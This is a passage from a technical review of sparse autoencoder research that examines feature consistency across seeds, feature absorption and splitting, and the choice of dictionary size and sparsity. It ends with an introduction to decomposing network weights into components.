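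### A consistency score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They want researchers to report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and they propose a score for it, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. If both dictionaries have D atoms of length one, the score is

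(1/D) Σ |a_i · b_π(i)|

where a_i is an atom from the first run and π is the one-to-one matching that makes the sum largest. Identical dictionaries score 1 even if their atoms are in a different order.

The absolute value treats an atom and its opposite as the same feature. This is harmless if latents can be negative. In most SAEs they can't, so an atom for "warmer" and an atom for "colder" would be separate features, and the score could count them as a match.

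For top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues report a score of about 0.80. This seems very different from 30%, partly because 0.80 is an average and 30% is the share of pairs above a threshold. If 30% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.60, the average would be 0.71.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. If only 30% of the atoms had a cosine above 0.7 with their partners, the average could be at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, even if every shared pair were identical. Song and colleagues' results are far from that extreme case. In one pair of runs, 83% of the atoms had a cosine of at least 0.58 with their partners. Combined with an average of 0.80, their figures imply that at least 46% of the atoms had a cosine above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match, which lowers their count further.

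The remaining difference probably comes from the SAEs themselves. Those trained on Llama had eight times as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between larger dictionaries. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency score for each type of SAE, so their figure shows how consistent SAEs on a small model can be with careful tuning. The 30% comes from a large dictionary that nobody had tuned for agreement.

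Similarity also varies between latents, which an average doesn't show. In Song and colleagues' top-k SAEs, the rarest latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Pairs with similar atoms also tended to get similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of the descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the pairs with the closest atoms and 1.7 for those with the least similar atoms.

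The two teams disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Top-k SAEs did best in Song and colleagues' tests. Their ReLU SAEs scored lower because many of the latents were rarely active. Gerasimov and colleagues' results are closer to those of Paulo and Belrose.

### A uniqueness theorem and its conditions

Song and colleagues also give conditions under which two top-k SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to the order and scale of the atoms. They build on Hillar and Sommer's theorem and require the following:

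- Each input activates at most k latents, which a top-k SAE guarantees.
- Both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly.
- The data includes a sufficiently varied set of combinations of features.
- If a code f has at most k active latents, decoding it and encoding the result returns f.

The last condition, which they call the round-trip property, replaces the spark condition, which nobody can check for a large dictionary. Write A for the dictionary and E for the encoder. If two codes f and f′ gave the same activation, then

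f = E(Af) = E(Af′) = f′

so they would have to be the same code. Researchers can measure how closely a trained SAE meets this condition by decoding and re-encoding some codes.

A standard encoder can't meet it exactly, however, if k is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions. Suppose latents i and j are active with strengths s and t. Before the top-k step, the encoder's value for latent i is

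s(w_i · a_i) + t(w_i · a_j) + b_i

where w_i is its encoder direction and b_i its bias. For this to equal s whatever the values of s and t, w_i · a_j must be zero. Each encoder direction would have to be perpendicular to every atom but its own, and a space of m dimensions has room for at most m such atoms. Song and colleagues accept an approximate round trip in practice. The dictionary may also have unique codes that a standard encoder fails to find.

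The condition on the data is as demanding as Hillar and Sommer's. Song and colleagues' smallest experiment has 16 true features with 3 active at a time, which gives 560 possible combinations, so the theorem requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 samples. They used 50,000, and their top-k SAEs still scored 0.97 against the true dictionary, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. The theorem helps explain why agreement is possible, but in the experiments agreement occurred with much less data than the theorem requires. For language models, Song and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of approximate consistency, not as proof that the features are unique.

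### Which latents come back

Comparing many runs shows which latents differ between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom whose cosine similarity to the latent's own atom was at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. They found that 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

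They then removed latents and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage, which is good evidence that an unstable latent usually contributes less.

Stable latents also carry most of the signal because there are many of them. Based on these frequencies, about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are stable and about 3 are unstable.

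The descriptions of stable and unstable latents also differ. The word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32% respectively. Unstable latents thus more often respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. An unstable latent may still matter to a researcher looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour, even if it hardly affects the average prediction.

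Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Hierarchical top-k trains one SAE to reconstruct activations at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The ReLU SAEs are by far the most stable but explain the least variance. JumpReLU has about a third as many unstable latents as top-k and explains almost as much variance with slightly fewer active latents. Song and colleagues found no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency, but this table suggests there can be one.

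### A plane without fixed axes

Latents that appear with only one seed may still describe a structure that SAEs find with other seeds. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and one group of features is spread evenly around the circle of points (cos θ, sin θ, 0) in the horizontal plane. In one run, the SAE learns three latents in this plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any point on the circle is then a sum of non-negative multiples of the two nearest latents. For example, the point at 30 degrees is 1.155 times the latent at 0 degrees plus 0.577 times the latent at 120 degrees.

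In another run, the latents are at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The same point is now 1.155 times the latent at 60 degrees plus 0.577 times the latent at 300. Both SAEs reconstruct the circle perfectly, with the same number of active latents and the same sparsity penalty on average, so training doesn't favor either. But each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match.

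The three latents from each run span the same plane. Projecting an activation (x, y, z) onto either set gives (x, y, 0), so any test that removes the whole plane has the same result for both runs. The data determines the plane but not the axes within it. If the points had clustered at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the first SAE would need one latent per point and the second would need two, so sparsity would determine the axes too.

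Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on 32-dimensional artificial data. They created 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time.

Rotation within the plane doesn't fully explain such a low figure, at least if the threshold was again 0.7. With four evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of a latent, which gives a cosine of at least 0.707 and would count as a match. The SAEs therefore probably used few latents for the plane, or used latents that mixed it with other features.

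In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupy much more than a plane. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively spans, was 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, or about 450 to 500. The stable latents' effective rank was about 80%. Some of this difference is expected, because there are about five times as many stable latents, and a smaller set of vectors tends to have a lower effective rank. Large subspaces also overlap a good deal by chance. A random subspace of 470 dimensions would capture about 61% of the variance of vectors spread evenly over 768.

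A classifier that predicts from an atom's direction whether its latent is unstable provides better evidence that something recurs across runs. When trained on one run, it worked almost as well on another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its "unstable" predictions that are right, was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every latent unstable. Unstable latents therefore tend to appear in the same region of activation space, although Gerasimov and colleagues accept that different choices of axes may not account for all of them.

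### Making runs agree

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) makes SAEs more stable by limiting where their atoms can point. Each atom must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The paper compares this approach with five other dictionary learning methods on four vision models. Small changes to the training data could change ordinary SAEs significantly. Traditional dictionary learning was more stable but reconstructed the activations less well.

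However, the restriction can rule out the correct features. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither is ever more than twice as strong as the other. Every activation then points between the directions of (2, 1) and (1, 2), and so does every average of activations. No atom can therefore come within 26 degrees of either feature.

Wang and colleagues instead impose an order on the latents. During training, their SAE has to reconstruct each activation from only the first ℓ latents, with ℓ varying at random, so the most useful latents have to come first. On artificial data, agreement between runs was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary top-k SAE. An order wouldn't help in the circle example, because all directions in the plane are equally useful and any of them could come first.

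Wang and colleagues found mixed results when they compared their ordered SAE on Gemma-2 2B with Matryoshka SAEs, which order groups of latents rather than individual ones. The ordered SAE's latents had a more consistent order, and the earliest ones agreed better between runs. But average agreement over all 4,096 latents was lower, and reconstruction was slightly worse. A consistent order makes latents easier to look up, but agreement between the atoms themselves matters more, because the Hungarian algorithm already handles differences in order.

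Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can have identical atoms and still use different ones for the same activation, as with the two codes for (1, 1) in the three-atom dictionary. So besides comparing atoms, they check whether matched latents are active on the same inputs.

Their SAE modifies a top-k SAE by allowing negative latents, so one atom can represent two opposite directions, and by penalizing overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together. In one version, the encoder also refines the latents over five steps instead of computing them in one.

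The penalty aims to keep the length of a code close to the length of the activation it produces:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary, and the condition must hold for every z that uses only latents active in either of two observed codes. If two observed codes produce the same activation, their difference z satisfies Dz = 0. When δ is below 1, the left-hand inequality then implies that z is zero, so the codes are equal. Checking only combinations that occur in the data is much more practical than checking every possible combination.

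Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs that meet this condition must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if reconstruction errors are small on almost every input and the features occur in varied enough combinations. On artificial data, the version with all three changes raised the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from 0.61 to 0.999. But the features in that data could be negative, which put ordinary top-k SAEs at a disadvantage.

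The improvement was much smaller on Pythia-160M, where each SAE had 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time. The last column converts the reported overlap into an approximate number of latents:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of atoms | Active latents in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.81 | 23 of 40 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 31 of 40 |
| Also with penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 28 of 40 |
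| Also with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 22 of 40 |

For the ordinary top-k SAEs, the average cosine of 0.81 is close to the main value Song and colleagues report, but two runs share only about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical token. Describing what the model represents on a particular prompt therefore requires checking the codes as well as the atoms.

Allowing negative values accounts for most of the improvement on Pythia but raises the reconstruction error by about 7%. Adding the penalty makes the codes slightly less consistent on Pythia, though it helps on a vision model. The five-step encoder has the lowest error, but its atoms and sets of active latents agree less than those of an ordinary top-k SAE. So no version improves both reconstruction and these two measures of agreement on real activations. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the five-step version is held back because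 it is hard to train.

Gerasimov and colleagues train several ordinary SAEs, remove near-duplicates, and build a new SAE from the latents that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and was much more stable. The main drawback is having to train the extra SAEs. Because the method selects latents that recur across runs, it also can't recover the individual features in a region where every run learns different axes.

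### Stable or real

A stable latent could reflect something the language model has learned, or just be an artifact of the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Most of the stable latents disappeared, so stability depends on what the model learned, not only on the SAE's design or the text. Automatic descriptions of the random model's latents could still score highly, so a convincing description is weaker evidence of learning than reappearance in other runs.

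Different runs can make the same mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' artificial data, the atoms of two ordinary SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true atoms. If their mistakes had been unrelated, each SAE should have been at least as close to the truth as to the other SAE, so they must have shared some mistakes. Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs was a practical lower bound on how well an SAE recovers the truth, but that bound did not hold in Wang and colleagues' data.

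We should expect SAEs trained from different seeds to share mistakes when the training objective favours the wrong features. For example, if a model stores "dog" as an addition to "animal", Dorrell's result implies that every well-trained SAE will merge the two in the same way, so changing the seed won't reveal the mistake. Similarly, principal components are almost perfectly reproducible, but this doesn't prove that a model computes with them.

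Disagreement between SAEs doesn't show that either is wrong. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The SAEs scored 0.95 against the true dictionary but only 0.77 against each other. The first score counts only the 80 best matches, while the second also includes the spare latents, which can differ between runs without stopping the SAEs from recovering the true features. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, they can't both be correct. That holds if the mechanisms are competing claims about single directions, but two sets of axes for the same plane can both describe it correctly.

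In a 2025 preprint, Song and colleagues respond to the view that SAEs offer only a useful way to divide up activations. They argue that even a merely useful description is more valuable if other researchers can reproduce it. This is a good reason to measure stability, since stable latents let researchers reuse one another's descriptions. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers would still have to intervene on it. If the feature is a plane whose axes change from run to run, they should intervene on the whole plane, because changing one latent would test a direction that depends on the random seed.

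## Choosing the size and sparsity of a feature dictionary

Researchers keep the design of the SAE fixed when they compare random seeds. That design includes how many latents the SAE has and how many of them can be active at once, and both choices affect what the latents respond to.

The training loss can't determine the number of latents, because it keeps falling as the dictionary grows. A larger SAE can have the same latents as a smaller one and leave the rest unused, so its best possible loss is never higher. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304. The reconstruction error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14, with an average of 35 to 44 latents active per token.

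The sparsity penalty also favours larger dictionaries, because one atom pointing straight at an activation incurs a smaller penalty than two atoms that add up to it. Dorrell concludes that, with enough latents, one optimal dictionary has a separate atom for every data point. Fewer atoms are enough if many data points lie on the same ray from a central point. When Dorrell trained 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four were active, one for each arm. The loss therefore stops improving at a dictionary size that depends on how many directions the data points lie in, not on how many features the network represents.

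### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an SAE with a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters instead. Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for those starting with uppercase "L". Anyone who wants to detect the letter can use both.

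Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should respond to, and a more specific latent represents the general feature there instead, as in the earlier example of "animal" and "dog". Suppose a parent feature means "starts with S" and a child feature means "is the word *short*", and the child is present in a share q of the parent's cases. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature, so it uses 1 + q latents on average when the parent is present. An absorbing dictionary merges the parent into the child's atom, so it uses only (1 − q) + q = 1 latent. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so choosing the sparser one favors the absorbing dictionary over the faithful one.

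Chanin and colleagues prove that training can slide into absorption gradually. Let f₁ and f₂ be the perpendicular directions of parent and child. If the child's atom is f₂ + δf₁ and the parent latent drops to 1 − δ when both are present, the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

for any δ between 0 and 1. The sum of the two latents, averaged over the parent's cases, is 1 + q(1 − δ), which falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the child's atom grow longer than the others. If all atoms must have length one, full absorption costs 1 + 0.41q instead of 1, which is still less than 1 + q.

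They confirmed this with four artificial features. The parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so q was 0.2. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the child occurred only with the parent, the SAE absorbed the parent's direction. When the parent's strength also varied, absorption was partial. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent dropped to about 0.2 instead of zero.

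Chanin's team looked for absorption in the language model Gemma-2-2B using a task with easily checked answers, naming the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and found the SAE latent closest to each probe. In layer 3, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much in the S direction. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had little effect once the researchers had taken the S direction out of its atom.

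Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds from the Gemma Scope collection and smaller sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, it was more common in those with more latents or fewer active ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces it. Because of absorption, a latent that seems to detect deceptive behaviour, for example, could fail to activate in some cases of it, and the examples that activate the latent most would not show this.

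### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents between them, which they call stitching. If adding a latent from a larger SAE reduces a smaller one's error, the smaller SAE was missing information. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified the latents by their atoms. For GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its atom's cosine similarity to every atom in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

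Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar latent. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower, so the novel latents account for about half of the improvement. Different random seeds can't explain most of the novel latents, because 94% of latents had a match in comparisons between SAEs of the same size.

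The larger SAE's other latents mostly repeat information that the smaller SAE already has, but with fewer latents active at once. Some resemble several of the smaller SAE's latents combined. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents and use two for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. Sparsity favours the nine combinations even though the network represents six features.

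Leask's team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first to see whether large SAEs contain such compounds. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each of the 49,152 atoms from about four of these latents. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, where chance was 20%. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of a similarly sized SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

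However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, so the shared parts may leave out much of what is specific to "Einstein". A meta-SAE with a different size or sparsity might also have given different parts.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Small SAEs are incomplete and large ones contain latents that break down further, so Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives canonical units. They recommend trying several sizes for each task. When they tested how well single latents detect known properties of a text, the effect of size varied by dataset.

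These results are good evidence against the smallest dictionaries. The case against large ones is weaker, because the number of latents grew 128-fold while the average number active rose only from 35 to 44. The limit on active latents, rather than the dictionary size, could have caused the compounds.

### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features really present. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity.

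A simplified calculation shows why a low L0 distorts the atoms. Suppose feature A is present in a share p of all inputs and a share r of the inputs that contain feature B. If L0 is too low for the SAE to use a latent for A on inputs that contain B, its bias (a constant added to every reconstruction) supplies A's average, p. The reconstructions of those inputs then fall short on A by r − p on average. The SAE can reduce its error by adding r − p times A's direction to B's atom. If p = 0.4, it adds 0.2 of A when r = 0.6 and subtracts 0.2 when r = 0.2. B's atom is undistorted only if the features are uncorrelated, so that r = p.

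Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern with five artificial features, an average of two of which were present in each input. They used a batch top-k SAE, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so L0 need not be a whole number. At L0 = 2, the SAE learned the true features. At L0 = 1.8, even an SAE that started with the true features moved away from them. The atoms of four features gained a component of the fifth feature, with the same sign as the correlation between each feature and the fifth.

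In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. A researcher comparing dictionaries on a plot of error against sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. SAEs that started training with too many active latents recovered once the researchers lowered L0 to 11, but those that started with too few never fully recovered.

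For a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Mixing makes atoms point in more similar directions, so the paper proposes choosing the L0 at which the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms is lowest. This worked in artificial data, where the true features were perpendicular. A language model's features may already overlap, which makes the measure harder to interpret. Still, in Gemma-2-2B it gave about the same L0 as the one at which a few latents best detected known properties. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

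A low L0 could also explain part of the evidence on absorption. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a batch top-k SAE with two active latents, trained on artificial data with 12 features. Their stated probabilities give an average of 2.14 features present, so the limit was slightly too low. With enough active latents, a faithful dictionary would have had no error, and training a top-k SAE would not have favored the absorbing dictionary over it. A sparsity penalty always favors the absorbing dictionary, because each active latent adds to the penalty.

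### Counting bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues also use description length to choose an SAE's size and sparsity. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, they pick the one with the shortest description.

An experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, compared SAEs of different widths by description length. Narrow SAEs needed many active latents, which responded to small fragments of digits, and recording the values of these latents took many bits. Very wide SAEs needed few active latents, but these looked almost like whole digits, and it took more bits to specify which ones were active. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. Strokes are a sensible way to divide up digits, but MNIST has no list of true features to check them against.

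We can roughly apply the same idea to the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues. Their errors differ, so the errors need a price in bits too. If the errors are Gaussian and equally large in all 768 dimensions, dividing the squared error by r saves 384 log₂ r bits per token. The latents cost at most L0 × (7 + log₂ D) bits, as before. The last two columns compare each SAE with the smallest one:

| Latents | Active | Error | Bits for latents | Bits saved on error | Net change |
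|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 | 284 | −10 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 | 396 | −54 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 449 | −75 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 482 | −30 |

Unlike the training loss, this count has a minimum, at a dictionary size of 49,152. At 8 bits per number, the savings from this larger dictionary offset the extra bits needed to store it after about 4 million tokens. But the differences between sizes are small, and a different precision or a better model of the errors could change which size is best.

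The choice of code also affects whether splitting pays. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features that are either present or absent. An SAE can give each its own latent, or add a third latent for the combination and use the first two only when one feature appears alone. The third latent always lowers L0. If each latent has its own code, a latent that is active with probability p costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

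bits per input. Let both features have probability 0.1. If they are independent, two latents cost 0.938 bits and three cost 0.954, so the extra latent isn't worth it. If the features occur together in 5% of inputs, three latents cost only 0.859 bits. Description length thus allows a compound when the combination is common enough.

Minimizing description length doesn't prevent absorption if each latent has its own code. In the example where the parent has probability 0.25 and the child 0.05, the faithful dictionary needs H(0.25) + H(0.05) = 1.098 bits, while the absorbing one needs H(0.20) + H(0.05) = 1.008. Ayonrinde's team also describes a tree-shaped code that encodes a child only when its parent is active. With this code, the faithful dictionary takes H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.2) = 0.992 bits, less than the absorbing one. But the absorbing dictionary would also take 0.992 bits with a code that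 exploited the fact that its latents are never active together. The two dictionaries would then tie, and choosing between them would require another criterion.

### Several sizes at once

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, contain nested dictionaries of different sizes. According to Dorrell, splitting and absorption were two of the problems that motivated them. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations from the first group of latents alone, from the first two groups together, and so on. The loss adds up the errors at every size.

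This discourages absorption. Suppose the parent latent is in the first group and the child latent is in the second, and both features are present with strength 1. If the parent latent is active, the first group's reconstruction leaves out only the child feature, for a squared error of 1. If the child latent has absorbed the parent feature, the parent latent is inactive and the reconstruction leaves out both features, for an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds q to the average error over the parent's cases, where q is the fraction of those cases in which the child is also present. It saves at most q times the weight of the sparsity penalty, so the faithful dictionary has the lower loss if that weight is below 1.

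But the nested loss also distorts the parent's atom slightly. The first group can reduce its error by pointing the atom a little towards the child, as f₁ + t f₂. If the parent latent stays at 1 and no latent can cancel the surplus when the child is absent, the two errors add up to

2(1 − q)t² + q(1 − t)²

which is smallest at t = q/(2 − q). With q = 0.2, the parent's atom contains about 0.11 of the child's direction. This is the same kind of mixing as with a low L0, because the first group has no latent for the child. Someone also still has to choose the sizes of the groups and the number of active latents.

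### Whether parents come back

Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to disagree about what happens as an ordinary SAE gets larger. Dorrell argues that the training objective rules out hierarchies, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predict that a large enough SAE will contain both parent and child features.

Dorrell derives a condition that any two latents in an optimal dictionary must meet. If each latent is rescaled so that its average is 0 and its value when silent is −1, then minus the cosine similarity of the two atoms must lie between the lowest and highest values that one latent takes when the other is silent. For example, a "labrador" latent is silent whenever a "dog" latent is, so its only value on those inputs is −1. The cosine similarity must then be 1, which would make the two atoms identical. Splitting and absorption both avoid this by making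 the latents mutually exclusive.

When Dorrell tested 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 on the kind of text used in training, none violated the condition. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the SAE to French or German Wikipedia, code, or other layers. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active every time a certain grammatical latent was. The condition is easy to meet because it depends on extreme values. A single input that strongly activates "labrador" but not "dog" could be enough to meet it. Still, the test supports the view that the SAE follows its training objective, so the absence of strict hierarchies among its latents is not evidence that GPT-2 lacks them.

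Peng and colleagues assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for all of these features still recovers the most common ones. With a dictionary of size m, a feature is recoverable if its frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, for example, a dictionary four times as large is only guaranteed to recover about twice as many features. In the team's simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than guaranteed.

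The two papers reach different conclusions about hierarchies because they assume different objectives. Dorrell's objective includes a sparsity penalty, so using fewer latents always helps. Peng's limits the number of active latents to the true number of features, with no benefit for using fewer. Feature strengths also matter. Full absorption requires the parent latent to have the value z₁ − z₂, where z₁ is the parent's strength and z₂ is the child's. This works if both strengths are 1, but if the child is ever stronger than the parent, the value would be negative, and SAE latents can't be negative. Peng's theorem assumes that the child can be stronger. It guarantees only that latents are active on the right inputs, not that their atoms have the right directions.

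Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, meaning an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of atoms matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. The overlap between smaller and larger SAEs is consistent with the finding that larger SAEs contain many novel latents, because a larger dictionary can keep most of the old latents and add new ones.

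They also found parents that disappeared and came back. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" was active on words with four different beginnings:

| Latents | Active | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the parent latent. But the largest SAE also had four times as many active latents. When the team allowed 128 active latents at every size, the dip disappeared, and they suggest that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument, so the larger dictionary alone may not have brought the parent back.

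The theory would explain the "Einstein" compounds the same way, as a result of allowing only about 40 active latents in a dictionary of 49,152. To test this, researchers could train SAEs of that size on the same layer of GPT-2 with a much higher L0 and check whether the atoms still break down into shared parts. Peng and colleagues suggest extending their tests to the internal layers of language models.

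## Splitting a network's weights into simple components

An SAE divides up a layer's activations, but it doesn't show which of the network's weights produce a feature and which ones use it. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into a sum of components, only a few of which should matter on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the aim with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all possible weights. Removing that direction from the network's weights should change its output only on inputs where it uses the fact.

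### Many sums and many sets of weights

The simplest component is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ. Given an activation vector x, it computes the number v·x and outputs that multiple of u, so v is the direction it reads and u the direction it writes. Any weight matrix is a sum of such pieces. If the columns of U and V hold their write and read directions, then W = UVᵀ, and for any invertible matrix M

UVᵀ = (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ)

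As with dictionaries, M is harmless if it only reorders or rescales, but it changes the pieces if it mixes the directions. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which copies its input, is a sum of two rank-one matrices in many ways. Here are two of them:

```
1  0     1  0     0  0     ½  ½      ½ −½
0  1  =  0  0  +  0  1  =  ½  ½  +  −½  ½
```

In the first sum, each piece copies one coordinate. In the second, one piece copies the part of the input along the diagonal and the other copies the part perpendicular to it.

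Many different settings of the weights also compute the same function. In a layer of ReLU neurons, we can swap two neurons together with their weights, or double a neuron's bias and incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, without changing the function. Attention heads allow a larger set of changes. A head applies a value matrix W_V and later an output matrix W_O, and we can replace them with R W_V and W_O R⁻¹, for any invertible matrix R, without changing the result. In a model with 24 heads of 128 dimensions each, these choices of R alone give 24 × 128², or 393,216, degrees of freedom.

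These exact symmetries are harmless for a decomposition. When R changes the value matrix, each piece uvᵀ becomes (Ru)vᵀ, and the pieces of the output matrix change by the inverse. Any subset of the new pieces gives a network that behaves exactly like the one from the corresponding old pieces. Two networks that merely behave alike on the training data have no such correspondence between their pieces, and their components may differ in content.

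### What each demand rules out

Braun and colleagues require that the components add up to the network's weights, that as few as possible be needed on each input, and that each be as simple as possible. Later versions of the method also require that removing any combination of the unneeded components does not change the output.

Requiring the components to add up to the original weights rules out a substitute network that produces the same outputs with different weights, but it leaves M free. Also requiring few components per input can determine M. If the copying layer only receives inputs of the form (a, 0) or (0, b), the first sum needs one component per input and the second needs two. If inputs point in all directions, both sums need both components for almost every input, so neither is better.

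But counting components per input also favors lookup tables. Suppose the copying layer receives three inputs, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle of radius 1. We can give each input x its own component, xxᵀ, which copies that input exactly. These three components add up to 1.5 times the identity, so we add a leftover component of −0.5 times the identity to make the total equal the identity. Copying each input then takes only one component, whereas with one component per coordinate, the inputs at 120 and 240 degrees each require both.

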